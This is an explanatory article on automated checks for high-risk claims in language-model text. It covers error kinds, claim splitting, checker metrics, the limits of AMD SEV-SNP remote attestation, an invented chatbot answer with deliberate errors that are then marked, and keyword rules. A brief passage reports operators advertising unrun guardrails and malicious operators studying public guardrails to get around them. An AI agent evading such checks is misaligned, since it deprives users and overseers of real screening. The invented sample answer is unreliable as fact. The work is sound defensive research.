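# Automated checks on high-risk claims in language-model text: rules, citation checks and second-pass review

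## What is an automated check on a claim, and what kinds of error can it look for?

An automated check on a claim is a test that a program runs on a finished text before anyone relies on it. A claim is a single statement from the text that can be true or false. The program, called a checker or verifier, compares the claim with something else, such as a reference table, a cited article or another sentence in the text, and returns a pass or a flag. These checks have become more urgent because people now use text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decide which treatment to give, which court case to cite and which computer to trust with secrets.

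### Why check single claims, and which ones

A language model writes by predicting likely sequences of words, and its wrong sentences read as smoothly as its right ones, so good prose is not evidence of accuracy. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, a notice from the nonprofit patient-safety organization ECRI, warns that chatbots sound confident even when their answers are unreliable.

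A single verdict on the whole text helps only a little. Huang and Lane (2026) point out in *SHAM-Bench* that such a verdict does not locate the error, whereas a detector that marks the faulty words lets an editor keep the rest. If an answer has nineteen sound sentences and one that gives a wrong dose, the reader needs to know which sentence is wrong.

A high-risk claim could lead somebody to a harmful decision if it is wrong or is stated without its limits. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026), a checker for veterinary answers, rates this risk from 1 to 5. The rater judges how much harm would follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, regardless of whether the claim is right. A drug dose scores 5, a first-line treatment 4, a drug's half-life in the blood 3, its mechanism of action 2, and the expansion of an abbreviation 1. Neighboring sentences can change the score.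 "The maximum dose tested was 8 mg/kg" scores 1 alone, as a detail of study design, but 4 beside "no adverse effects were observed at any dose level", because together they read as a safety limit.

High-risk claims appear in fields as different as medicine, law and computer security. In medicine, ECRI asked a chatbot whether a surgical team could place an electrosurgical return electrode, the pad that carries current back out of the patient, over the shoulder blade. The chatbot approved the placement, which risks burns. In law, a US federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 over a brief drafted largely or wholly with AI (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact in the brief. In computer security, an example is the false claim that "remote attestation proves that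 the server's software is secure". In remote attestation, a computer sends signed evidence of what software it loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such system, explains that this evidence identifies the code but does not show that it is secure. An engineer who believed the claim might send private records to a machine running flawed code.

### Six kinds of error

| Kind of error | Example | What can expose it |
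|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A brief cites *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case that does not exist | A catalog of real sources |
| Real source that does not support the claim | A brief cites *Edwards v. General Motors* on how appeals courts review certain sanctions, a subject absent from that decision | The text of the source |
| False statement | "The return electrode may go over the shoulder blade" | A reliable reference, or a rule drawn from one |
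| Contradiction within the text | "Take at most four tablets a day" and, later, "take one tablet every four hours" | The rest of the text |
| Overstatement | "Attestation proves that the software is secure" | A source with the narrower wording, or a rule on strong words |
| Missing caveat | A chatbot proposes sodium bromide in place of table salt, with no specific health warning | A list of required caveats |

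The two legal examples look alike but need different checks. A lookup catches *Varghese*, a fake citation from a well-known 2023 case, but passes *Edwards* because it is a real decision. Elrod observes that the errors are now often of the second kind, with false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases, and that plainly fake cases are easier to recognize.

Lack of support is also different from falsehood. Kartáč and colleagues told their human raters that a claim can be true even if the cited excerpt does not support it, and that an excerpt can support a claim even when the source itself is mistaken. Among false statements, *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, separates those that contradict established knowledge from fabrications that nobody can verify. A checker can refute the first kind by pointing to a reference. It may find no evidence for or against an invented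 detail about an obscure device, and can then report only that it found none.

Unlike the other errors, a missing caveat leaves no wrong words in the text to mark. The sodium bromide example is a real case. The Jerusalem Post reports that ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide to a 60-year-old man who wanted to give up table salt, and according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, he bought it online, consumed it and developed bromide poisoning. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), which draws on scientists' reviews of answers about their own papers, separates "incorrect" from "incomplete" for this reason. An answer can be either, both or neither, and the repair is to audit its details if it is incorrect and to search for what it left out if it is incomplete.

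The line between an overstatement and a missing caveat is not sharp. "Drug X never harms the liver" is an overstatement, and a checker can flag the word "never". "Drug X relieves pain" is missing a caveat if the leaflet it appears in doesn't mention the liver. Adding the same sentence about liver risk might fix both. A claim can also need a caveat even when its source is good. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim locally while the surrounding context or a missing condition defeats it. A checker that reads only the quoted passage will pass such a claim.

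### The parts of a checker

Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2024) list seven components of published systems in their survey *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models*, from detecting claims to writing an explanation, and note that many systems use only some of them. Nearly all designs split the text into claims, choose what to compare each claim with, reach a verdict, and act on it.

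*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, Microsoft Research, 2025) introduces Claimify, a tool that splits text into claims in three stages, each a prompt to a language model. It first selects sentences with verifiable content and removes anything unverifiable, such as opinion. Next it checks whether readers who saw the question and the context would agree on one reading of any ambiguous sentence, and sets the sentence aside if they would not. Finally it breaks each remaining sentence into claims that make sense alone, with inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

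In a good split of a text into claims, the claims must be true if the text is true (entailment), and they must capture everything verifiable in it (coverage). Each claim must also keep its meaning when it stands alone (decontextualization). Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles features John Smith's support for government regulations, and the splitter writes "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might find that Smith opposes rules for AI and flag a sentence that was sound. To test whether a claim has enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson write a second version with as much context as possible, gather evidence for each version separately, and see whether the verdicts agree.

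When a splitter breaks high-risk text into separate claims, the most harmful context to lose is a condition. If it shortens "Drug X is safe for adults with healthy kidneys" to "drug X is safe", it creates an overstatement that the writer never made. General fact-checking can reasonably skip sentences set aside as ambiguous, but a dosing instruction with two readings is dangerous in itself, so a checker for high-risk text should flag it.

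There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a claim. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, and each of those could be split further, down to "California exists". Smaller pieces are easier to check, but errors in judging them add up. Suppose a claim has four pieces and passes only if all four pass. A checker that wrongly rejects 5% of sound pieces, independently of one another, will then reject about 19% of sound claims (1 − 0.95⁴). For this reason, *AtomCite* (2026), a checker for page citations, judges each claim as a whole and uses the finer split only for detailed audits. Dey and Collomosse use the pieces to guide the search for evidence, then have the model judge that evidence against the full claim.

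The errors a checker can find depend on what it compares the claim with. For example, an invented leaflet says, "Adults may take at most four tablets of drug X a day. Take one tablet every four hours." A fixed rule could compare the four-tablet limit with the permitted daily dose in a table. A checker with access to the cited drug label could check whether the label gives that limit. Comparing the two sentences with each other exposes a contradiction, since one tablet every four hours makes six a day. A list of required caveats might include "do not combine with alcohol", which the leaflet omits. Each comparison misses most of the errors the others catch, so the leaflet could pass three of them and still be dangerous.

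Dmonte and colleagues give the usual verdict labels as "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". A checker needs a policy for the last label, which can count as a pass for a remark about a film but should count as a flag for a dose. Some checkers instead return a number, which is compared with a threshold to produce a pass or a flag.

**Action.** A flag can block the text, send it to a person, mark the claim for the reader or prompt a rewrite. The response can also depend on the stakes. Kartáč and colleagues compute how much of a passage's potential harm rests on unsupported claims:

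unsupported share = Σ wᵖ(1 − v) / Σ wᵖ

Here w is a claim's harm score from 1 to 5, v is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not, and the sums run over all claims in the passage. The exponent p is 2.426, which gives claims scored 5 half the total weight when all five scores are equally common. For a passage with one dose (score 5) and one background fact (score 2), the unsupported share of the weight is about 0.90 if only the dose lacks support and 0.10 if only the background fact does. An unweighted count of claims would give 0.50 in both cases.

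### How to score a checker

To measure a checker, somebody must know the right answers. They come from human judges, or from planted errors, which a tester puts into the text on purpose. Suppose a checker reads 100 claims, 20 of which contain an error:

| | Claim has an error | Claim is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Checker passes it | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

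- The **detection rate**, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags: 16/20 = 80%.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of sound claims that it flags: 8/80 = 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that point to a real error: 16/24 = 67%. It depends on how common errors are, and falls as they become rarer even if the first two rates stay put.
- **F1** combines precision and detection rate in their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.667 × 0.80 / (0.667 + 0.80) = 0.73.

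Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 88% here. But a program that passed every claim without reading it would reach 80% and detect no errors. Huang and Lane prefer F1 because the sound claims, which are the majority, cannot dominate it. However, F1 counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, and for a high-risk claim the miss is usually worse.

**Cohen's kappa** measures how far two judges (a checker and a person, or two people) agree beyond what chance would produce. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the table, the checker and the true labels agree on 88 claims of 100. Chance alone would give 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.656, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is the score of the program that passes everything.

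The **area under the curve** measures how well a checker that gives each claim a numerical suspicion score ranks faulty claims above sound ones. Lowering the score threshold for flagging a claim catches more errors but raises more false alarms, and the curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty claim scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. If two faulty claims score 0.9 and 0.4 and two sound ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four possible faulty-sound pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The area doesn't determine where to set the threshold.

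### What "lightweight" means

A lightweight check takes seconds and costs cents per text. It doesn't require a new experiment or an expert to read each answer, though an expert may have written the rule or list of caveats it uses. It therefore relies on existing written material and will enforce any errors in it, such as a wrong dose in a reference table.

Fixed rules are the cheapest option. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation checkers, puts the cost of rule-based tools at a fraction of a cent per reference and that of a single model call at cents. It puts systems that let the model search with tools at two to five times the cost of a single call. Model calls are billed by the token, which is a word or part of a word. *PremiseCheck* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, and $0.75 and $4.50 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A check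 that reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 would cost 2.5 cents on the larger model and about 0.4 cents on the smaller. *CoVer* (2026) estimates similar costs for 13 set-ups of claim-checking methods, from 0.3 to about 2.4 cents per request.

At those rates, checking twenty claims one by one costs 50 cents on GPT-5.5 and 7.5 cents on the smaller model. Sending all the claims from one passage in a single call, as Kartáč and colleagues do, costs less because the model processes the source excerpts only once.

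## What does remote attestation prove, and what must a statement about it admit?

Remote attestation is usually used in the cloud, where a customer rents a virtual machine, a software simulation of a complete computer, on a provider's server. The provider's hypervisor, the program that runs many virtual machines on one server, can normally read and change anything in their memory. A trusted execution environment prevents this by isolating the customer's code and data inside the processor. AMD's version for its server chips, SEV-SNP, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts by the hypervisor to alter that memory.

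This isolation is of little use to a customer who cannot tell whether it is on. A dishonest provider could run the virtual machine without encryption, or run a different program, and claim otherwise. Remote attestation gives the customer signed evidence to check. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a large deployment in which the messaging app's AI features run on AMD and NVIDIA hardware of this kind, and the app uses attestation when it connects.

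### From launch to a verified report

The process starts when the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's first contents into memory, page by page (a page is a small block of fixed size). The AMD Secure Processor, a separate small processor on the same chip, hashes each page as it goes in. A cryptographic hash turns data of any length into a short number, and changing even one byte of the data changes the number. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, the result for each page feeds into the next:

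Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

D is the running result and SHA-384 is the hash function. The other terms record the page's address in memory, its type, and which parts of the virtual machine may use it. The final D is the measurement. Because each D is computed from the previous D and the page's address, the same pages in a different order or at different addresses give a different measurement.

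In a typical setup, the measurement covers the firmware that starts the virtual machine, the Linux kernel and its command line, a small initial file system, and the processor's starting state. It leaves out everything the machine loads after boot, such as disk contents and downloaded code.

Once the virtual machine is running, it can request a signed report of about one kilobyte from the Secure Processor. The report contains the measurement, the versions of the chip's firmware, the launch policy (for instance, whether debugging is possible) and 64 bytes that the virtual machine supplies. The customer can send a random number for the virtual machine to include in these bytes, then check that it appears in the report, which rules out a replayed older report. The virtual machine can also include a hash of its encryption key, which shows the customer that the connection ends inside the attested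 machine.

The Secure Processor signs the report with a key that it derives from secrets in the chip and from the firmware version, so each chip has its own key and a firmware update changes it. By design, old firmware cannot compute newer firmware's key, so a machine with a known flaw should not be able to pass for a patched one.

The customer, or software acting for the customer, then verifies the report in six steps:

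1. Receive the report, usually over an encrypted connection.
2. Read the chip's identifier, processor model and firmware version from it.
3. Fetch the matching certificates from AMD, together with the list of certificates that AMD has revoked.
4. Check the certificate chain. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key, which signs the chip's key. The customer should compare the root key with a copy obtained beforehand, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one.
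5. Check the signature on the report with the chip's key.
6. Compare the contents with the values they should have: the measurement, the policy, a minimum firmware version and the 64 supplied bytes.

The first five steps establish only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. A tampered program on a genuine chip also gets a valid signature, but over a different measurement, so the customer has to know the right measurement in advance. Someone must compute it from the same firmware, kernel and settings, and be able to rebuild each of them byte for byte, because even a different timestamp inside a compiled file changes the measurement. The owner can also sign the expected measurement before launch and give it to the hypervisor. The Secure Processor then will not start a machine whose measurement does not match.

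### What a valid report proves

The primer sets out the guarantee in two lists. Attestation proves that:

- genuine AMD hardware running SEV-SNP generated the report;
- that hardware has a specific version of firmware and microcode, the chip's own low-level code;
- the virtual machine started from a specific set of bytes;
- the virtual machine supplied the 64 bytes of custom data;
- a specific party authorized the launch, if the owner signed the expected measurement beforehand.

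It does not prove that:

- the code is correct or secure;
- the virtual machine has stayed free of compromise since launch;
- the hypervisor behaves correctly outside the protected boundary;
- side channels leak nothing;
- the code does what its vendor claims.

The first limit is that a measurement identifies code but does not show that the code is safe. If the code contains a backdoor, the report will still carry a correct measurement. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also warns that the technology does not protect an application with weak passwords. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, write that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". They argue that a measurement is evidence of good code only if it can be traced to source code that somebody has audited and that others can rebuild.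 They kept the trusted part of their own attested program, a relay for requests to language models, to 851 lines. In a small trial, two AI coding agents audited it after ten violations of its security rules had been planted. One agent found eight and the other found all ten.

Another limit is that the measurement describes the machine only at launch, so it stays the same if an attacker breaks in an hour later. Even without an attack, as ANSSI explains, a machine can gain memory pages after start-up whose contents the measurement does not include. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of measured code checks the next piece before running it. In October 2025, ANSSI judged that no cloud provider offered virtual machines in which a customer could audit that whole chain.

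The WhatsApp system had a gap of this sort. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. According to the firm's post *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), which also describes the fixes, the system loaded configuration files after it had taken the measurement, so a change in those settings would not have shown up. The firm's list of findings, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), includes a high-severity finding that the attestation did not guarantee that a report was recent.

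The hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs, supplies its memory and carries its data to disks and networks. It can slow or stop the machine. Data that leaves protected memory needs its own encryption, and a valid report is not evidence that the customer's software encrypts it.

A side channel leaks information through the observable effects of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of a shared cache it touches. AMD's 2020 white paper, also titled *AMD SEV-SNP*, says that the hardware does not specifically prevent side-channel attacks on the processor's data structures, and leaves it to programmers to write sensitive code that resists them. When researchers reported further side channels against SEV-SNP, AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* classed them as outside the published threat model, the list of attacks that a design is meant to resist.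 AMD has closed some channels. For example, current chips can hide even the encrypted form of memory from the hypervisor, and the attestation report shows whether that feature is active. It is therefore accurate to say that side channels may leak data and that the risk depends on the chip and the software.

The last item on the list matters most for closed software. If the source code is public and the build is reproducible, a user can compute the expected measurement without trusting anyone. A public binary also allows this, though it is harder to inspect. If the vendor publishes neither, the user has to accept the vendor's expected value and learns only that "something with this digest is running" (Imamura 2026, *Attestable Audit*). Imamura proposes that a second trusted execution environment run automated audits of the secret source code and sign the verdicts, which would add some evidence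 about behavior.

### An attested fact-checker can still be wrong

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) quantified the difference between running the right code and getting the right result. They studied AI agents, which are language models that use tools to act on a user's behalf. An agent's operator may advertise a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's answers, and then not run it. To address this, their system loads a public guardrail into a trusted execution environment, takes the measurement, and passes the agent's answers through the guardrail. The signed report includes a hash of the answer, and normally of the user's question too. They built the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the user must trust Amazon to measure the code correctly.

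They then tampered with the system in three ways, and verification caught every attempt. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced a wrong measurement in 10 of 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the report broke the signature in 100 of 100 trials, and changing the answer after the fact produced a wrong hash in 100 of 100.

The guardrails themselves did much worse. Loki, a fact-checker that splits an answer into claims and searches the web for evidence on each, caught 81% of non-factual items but wrongly flagged 39% of factual ones. The other, a content filter named Llama Guard 3, recognized 54% of unsafe items.

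An attestation report is equally valid whether the guardrail's verdict is right or wrong, because the same measured code produces both. Jin and colleagues therefore say that nobody should advertise their proof as a proof of safety. They also point out that the measurement does not cover the operator's agent, because the agent enters the environment afterward. They add that the guardrail has to be public, so a malicious operator can study it and look for ways around it.

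### When the signature itself cannot be trusted

Remote attestation assumes that only a genuine chip can produce a valid signature. Researchers have shown more than once that this assumption can fail. SEV-SNP customers no longer need to trust the provider's whole software stack, but they depend heavily on AMD's keys and firmware instead.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used physical access to servers to forge attestation for Intel processors that counted as fully up to date, and to read secret keys from a protected AMD virtual machine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret of AMD's first SEV-SNP chips, code-named Milan, which let them forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes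 a separate software flaw that also allowed a malicious cloud host to forge AMD's reports.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves in place the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD told Shen and Qin that an internal expert saw no need for action on the Milan attack because it depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* adds that firmware updates have blocked the attack's first step since 2021. This is less reassuring for a customer who sees only the report, because a forged report can show the patched version number.

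When a vendor calls an attack "out of scope", it means that the vendor promises no protection against it, but some readers take it to mean that they need not worry about the attack. The primer describes an odd result in the cloud, where the design protects against the provider as operator of the hypervisor but relies on the same company, as owner of the building, not to attack the hardware. Sellers often claim that such machines are as private as a computer on the customer's own premises, and ANSSI comments that these assertions "come with many caveats". The agency still recommends turning the protection on, because it makes many attacks harder, but advises against relying on it when the customer considers the provider hostile.

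### The caveats a statement needs

A text that somebody may use to decide whether to trust an attested machine should state these limits:

1. Attestation identifies code. It does not show that the code is correct, secure or safe, and this also holds for an AI model or a safety filter.
2. The measurement describes the machine at launch. It does not cover what the machine loads later, or changes after launch.
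3. Side channels may still leak data.
4. Physical attacks on the running machine are outside the threat model, so a valid report is no protection against somebody who can tamper with the hardware.
5. For closed software, attestation shows which binary is running, and the user has only the vendor's word for what that binary does.
6. The evidence depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and researchers have forged reports on some processors.

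The more a text claims, the more of these caveats it needs. "The report identifies the code that the machine loaded at launch" needs none, because it claims nothing about behavior or later events. An answer that recommends an attested server for medical records needs all six, or all but the fifth if the software is open. Some claims need caveats that are not on the list. For example, a text that says service will be continuous has to add that the host can switch the virtual machine off.

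### The sample answer

The following answer is invented. Suppose that an engineer has asked a chatbot whether remote attestation makes it safe to use a language model on a rented AMD server, and that the chatbot replies:

> (1) Remote attestation proves that the model on the server is safe.
>
> (2) *Launch Evidence for Rented Servers* (Harwick and Osei, 2024) shows that the signed report lets a user check which code the server loaded at launch.
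>
> (3) Because the report was valid at start-up, the code has not changed since.
>
> (4) AMD's design excludes physical attacks from its threat model.
>
> (5) The hardware therefore protects the workload from an operator who tampers with the memory modules.
>
> (6) According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP*, attestation shows that code behaves as its vendor says.

Two of the six claims are true, and one of those has a worthless citation. The correct marking is:

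| Part of the answer | Marking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Overstatement | Attestation identifies code and says nothing about safety (caveat 1) |
| Sentence 2 | True, with an invented source | The report does allow this check, but the cited paper does not exist |
| Sentence 3 | False | A valid report at start-up is compatible with changed code now (caveat 2) |
| Sentence 4 | True | AMD states this itself |
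| Sentence 5 | False, and contradicts sentence 4 | Tampering with memory modules is a physical attack (caveat 4) |
| Sentence 6 | False, with a real source that does not support it | The primer lists this among the things that attestation does not prove (caveats 1 and 5) |
| Whole answer | Missing caveats | No sentence mentions side channels (caveat 3) or the possibility of forged reports (caveat 6) |

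Sentence 1 has a second error. Language models are large files, and a server may well read them from disk after boot. The measurement then does not identify the model unless the measured code checks the file before using it. A defensible version would be "Remote attestation lets a user check which software the server started with", which is close to sentence 2.

Sentence 2 needs a different source, but its claim can stay because the primer supports it. A reader who discovers the fake citation might reasonably reject the whole sentence and so lose the most useful statement in the answer.

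Sentence 3 is a claim about the whole time since launch, based on a measurement taken only at launch. A new report would not support the claim, because it would contain the same launch measurement even if an intruder had since changed the running program.

Sentence 4 simplifies the facts a little. AMD's 2020 white paper says the encryption can block certain physical attacks, such as removing memory chips and analyzing them elsewhere, but it treats attacks on the memory connection of a running machine as out of scope. The sentence is still accurate as a one-line summary, and AMD's 2025 reply to the researchers uses almost the same words.

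Sentence 5 goes wrong at the word "therefore". If physical attacks are outside the threat model, the design does not guarantee protection against an operator who tampers with the memory. It would be true to say that current firmware checks at boot for one kind of memory tampering, and that the signed report shows whether that check was completed. Sentence 5 extends this to tampering in general, which reassures the engineer about the operator, the person best placed to carry out such an attack.

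The error in sentence 6 is the hardest for a casual reader to catch. The primer is real, covers the right subject and discusses vendors' claims about their code, but its conclusion is the opposite of the one given in sentence 6.

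## What can a fixed rule catch?

A fixed rule is a test in ordinary code, such as a search for a phrase or a comparison of two numbers. It gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same text. Rules for checking text come in several kinds, and each has its own blind spot:

| Kind of rule | Example | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Required format | An answer about a server must name its processor and firmware version | A wrong version number |
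| Forbidden phrase | No answer may contain "cannot be hacked" | "No attacker can get in" |
| Trigger word that demands a caveat | An answer with "attestation" must also mention side channels | "Side channels are no concern" |
| Agreement between numbers or fields | The daily dose in the summary must equal the dose in the table | The same wrong dose in both places |
| Exact quotation | Words in quotation marks must occur in the cited source | A genuine quotation out of context |
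| Logical rule over extracted facts | If a design excludes an attack, the text may not promise protection from it | A fact that the model extracted wrongly |

Logical rules need a language model to turn sentences into facts first, so only the reasoning about those facts is fixed. The other kinds of rules can work directly on the characters of the text.

### Four rules for attestation text

Someone checking many answers about remote attestation could start with these rules. In them, "a form of" a word includes the word with different endings, such as "proves" and "proven" for "prove".

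```
RULE 1: forbidden phrase
  for each sentence:
    if it contains "attestation" and a form of "prove"
       and ("safe" or "secure"):
      flag the sentence

RULE 2: runtime caveat
  if the text contains "attestation"
     and no sentence contains both ("launch" or "start-up")
     and a form of "change":
    flag the text

RULE 3: physical caveat
  if the text contains "attestation"
     and does not contain "physical attack":
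    flag the text

RULE 4: side-channel caveat
  if the text contains "attestation"
     and does not contain "side channel":
    flag the text
```

Running them by hand on the sample answer gives:

| Rule | Verdict | Is the verdict right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flags sentence 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Pass, because of sentence 3 | No. Sentence 3 denies the caveat |
| 3 | Pass, because of sentence 4 | Only in part. Sentence 4 states the caveat, but sentence 5 denies it |
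| 4 | Flags the whole answer | Yes |

The rules find two of the answer's seven faults (five faulty sentences and two missing caveats) and raise no false alarms. Even this result overstates how well the rules work, because anyone who writes rules with the answer in view can pick words that match it.

Rule 1 can easily flag correct sentences and miss false ones. It flags the correct sentence "Attestation does not prove that the code is safe" because it contains all the words the rule searches for. It passes "A valid report means that nothing harmful is running on the server", which makes the same mistake as sentence 1 in different words. An exception for sentences with "not" before "prove" would remove the false alarm, but it would also let through the false sentence "Attestation is not a formality: it proves that the model is safe."

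Rule 2 checks for a sentence that mentions both launch and change, on the assumption that such a sentence will warn about changes after launch. Sentence 3 mentions both, but it falsely states that nothing has changed. The answer passes Rule 2 because of this false sentence and would fail if an editor deleted it.

When a keyword rule checks for caveats, a flag is more informative than a pass. An answer that never mentions side channels probably lacks the caveat, although the writer could have phrased it as "timing may leak data". If the words do appear, a keyword match doesn't show what the answer claims about them. Checking that usually requires asking a model.

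The trigger words have a similar gap, since an answer that mentions only "the signed report" triggers none of the four rules. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, studied this problem with Wikipedia's policy on neutral wording, where a sentence may share few words with the rule it breaks. They turned the policy into more than a hundred rules and had a model judge separately whether each one applied. A model given the matching rules repaired 68.2% of 107 disputed sentences, compared with 60.8% with the best search for similar-sounding policy passages. This method needs one model call for every pair of rule and sentence.

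### Numbers, fields and quotations

Values are easier to compare than warnings because there are fewer ways to write a number, but they still have to be in a comparable form. A plain text comparison of "two years" and "24 months" reports a mismatch, even though they are the same length of time. Before a rule can catch the contradictory doses in the leaflet for drug X, a person or a model has to fill in the number of tablets, the interval and the limit.

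An exact-quotation rule checks whether the quoted words appear in the source. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalog of ways to combine language models with rules, uses one to control what a model reports about a document. The model must return each statement with a verbatim quotation, and a program searches the document for that quotation. A fixed rule then accepts the statement only if the quotation is found and that kind of document can be a source for such a statement.

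How much this rule helps depends on how accurately the model quotes its source. With a small open model of 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the rule rejected correct values, and accuracy was 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone. In a pilot with a 20-billion-parameter model, the model quoted the source correctly in all 34 of its remarks, so the rule had nothing to remove.

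A genuine quotation can also mislead. The primer lists things that attestation does not prove, including an item on vendors' claims. A writer who copied that item without the list's heading could use it to support sentence 6 of the sample answer, and the quotation would pass the check. Very short matches are even riskier. Handschuh and colleagues point out that a search for "admitted" succeeds on "not admitted".

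They also describe a read-back check for text that has to convey known facts, such as a decision, an amount or a date. One model writes the text. A reader that receives only that text lists the facts it finds, and a fixed rule compares the list with the original facts. The reader has to be a different model or use a different prompt, because otherwise it may repeat the writer's misreading. The check would suit a summary of a signed attestation report, where the firmware version and launch policy are known, but not the sample answer, which has no list of agreed facts to compare against.

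Handschuh and colleagues cite one project that tried this on 2,078 instructions, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the second reader. The share whose meaning had changed fell from 4.6% to 0.2%, or from about 96 instructions to about 4. The effect is large, but the evidence is weak. The figures come from a results file that a team submitted to a hackathon in October 2026, and Handschuh and colleagues neither reran the test nor built the check in their own system. They summarize the result in one sentence, without explaining who or what decided that a meaning had changed. If the second reader decided, part of the drop was automatic, because the same model both filtered the instructions and judged the result. They also don't report how many sound instructions the second reader rejected, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

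### Checks that a model writes

Writing good rules takes time, and a model can do some of the work. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, start from a collection of model answers that already carry a label, right or wrong. Their system then searches for a few small Python functions that predict the label:

1. A model drafts up to three sets of functions.
2. The system runs each set on the labeled answers and scores it, mainly by F1. Large sets lose points, and sets that the search has rarely revised gain some.
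3. For the best-scoring set, a model studies ten wrongly accepted and ten wrongly rejected answers and diagnoses the faults.
4. Another model call writes up to three revised sets.
5. After 20 rounds of revision, the system keeps the set with the highest F1, and the smaller one in a tie.

The final sets contain one to six functions. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka sort them into seven categories: format, surface wording, presence of required content, internal consistency, proxies for correct reasoning, calculation or execution, and guards against cheating. Format checks, already the most common category before the search, became more common, as did consistency checks and reasoning proxies. Checks for required content became rarer.

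They tested how well five models write checks on four datasets, using answers from GPT-4.1. The table gives the set of checks with the highest final F1 for each dataset. The last column shows how GPT-4.1's accuracy changed when it could run the checks on a draft before answering.

| Dataset | Task | Answers | F1, first draft to final set | GPT-4.1's accuracy, without and with the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
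| AIME | Competition mathematics | 60 | 38.8 to 80.1 | 36.7% to 43.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 182 | 47.4 to 79.6 | 39.0% to 42.9% |
| ComplexFuncBench | Chains of function calls | 240 | 55.6 to 96.4 | 61.7% to 63.3% |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 300 | 29.4 to 81.5 | 34.7% to 51.7% |

The largest single gain was 55.0 points, from 30.1 to 85.1, for GPT-5.4's checks on function calls. Part of the gain reflects a low starting score. A program that rejected every answer in that dataset would score 27.7 if F1 is averaged over right and wrong answers, and two of the five models started at exactly that score.

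The scores also come from the best of 27 settings, measured on the same labeled answers that guided the search. A fairer test is to run the finished checks on answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The best instruction-following checks held up, with an F1 of 79.5. The F1 of GPT-5.4's function-call checks fell from 85.1 to 49.7, no better than that of their first draft.

Some of the winning functions are crude. One rejects a mathematics solution that contains the word "try" twelve or more times, and another checks program code for "maybe" and "probably". Such words may well be common in bad answers, but they don't make an answer wrong. Another function compares the final answer with a reference answer, which nobody has for a new question. A model also has to extract the fields that the functions use, so a fixed function can still receive wrong input.

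None of the datasets consists of factual prose with caveats. To use the method on attestation text, experts would first have to label a collection of answers, and the search could learn only from the kinds of error in that collection.

### Policies in formal logic

A logical rule can combine several conditions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a written policy such as a staff handbook. A model turns the handbook into variables and if-then rules, which the customer then reviews and tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives this example:

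```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

The rule grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. Suppose that a full-time employee who has worked there for 18 months asks about parental leave, and the chatbot answers yes. The service checks the answer in two steps:

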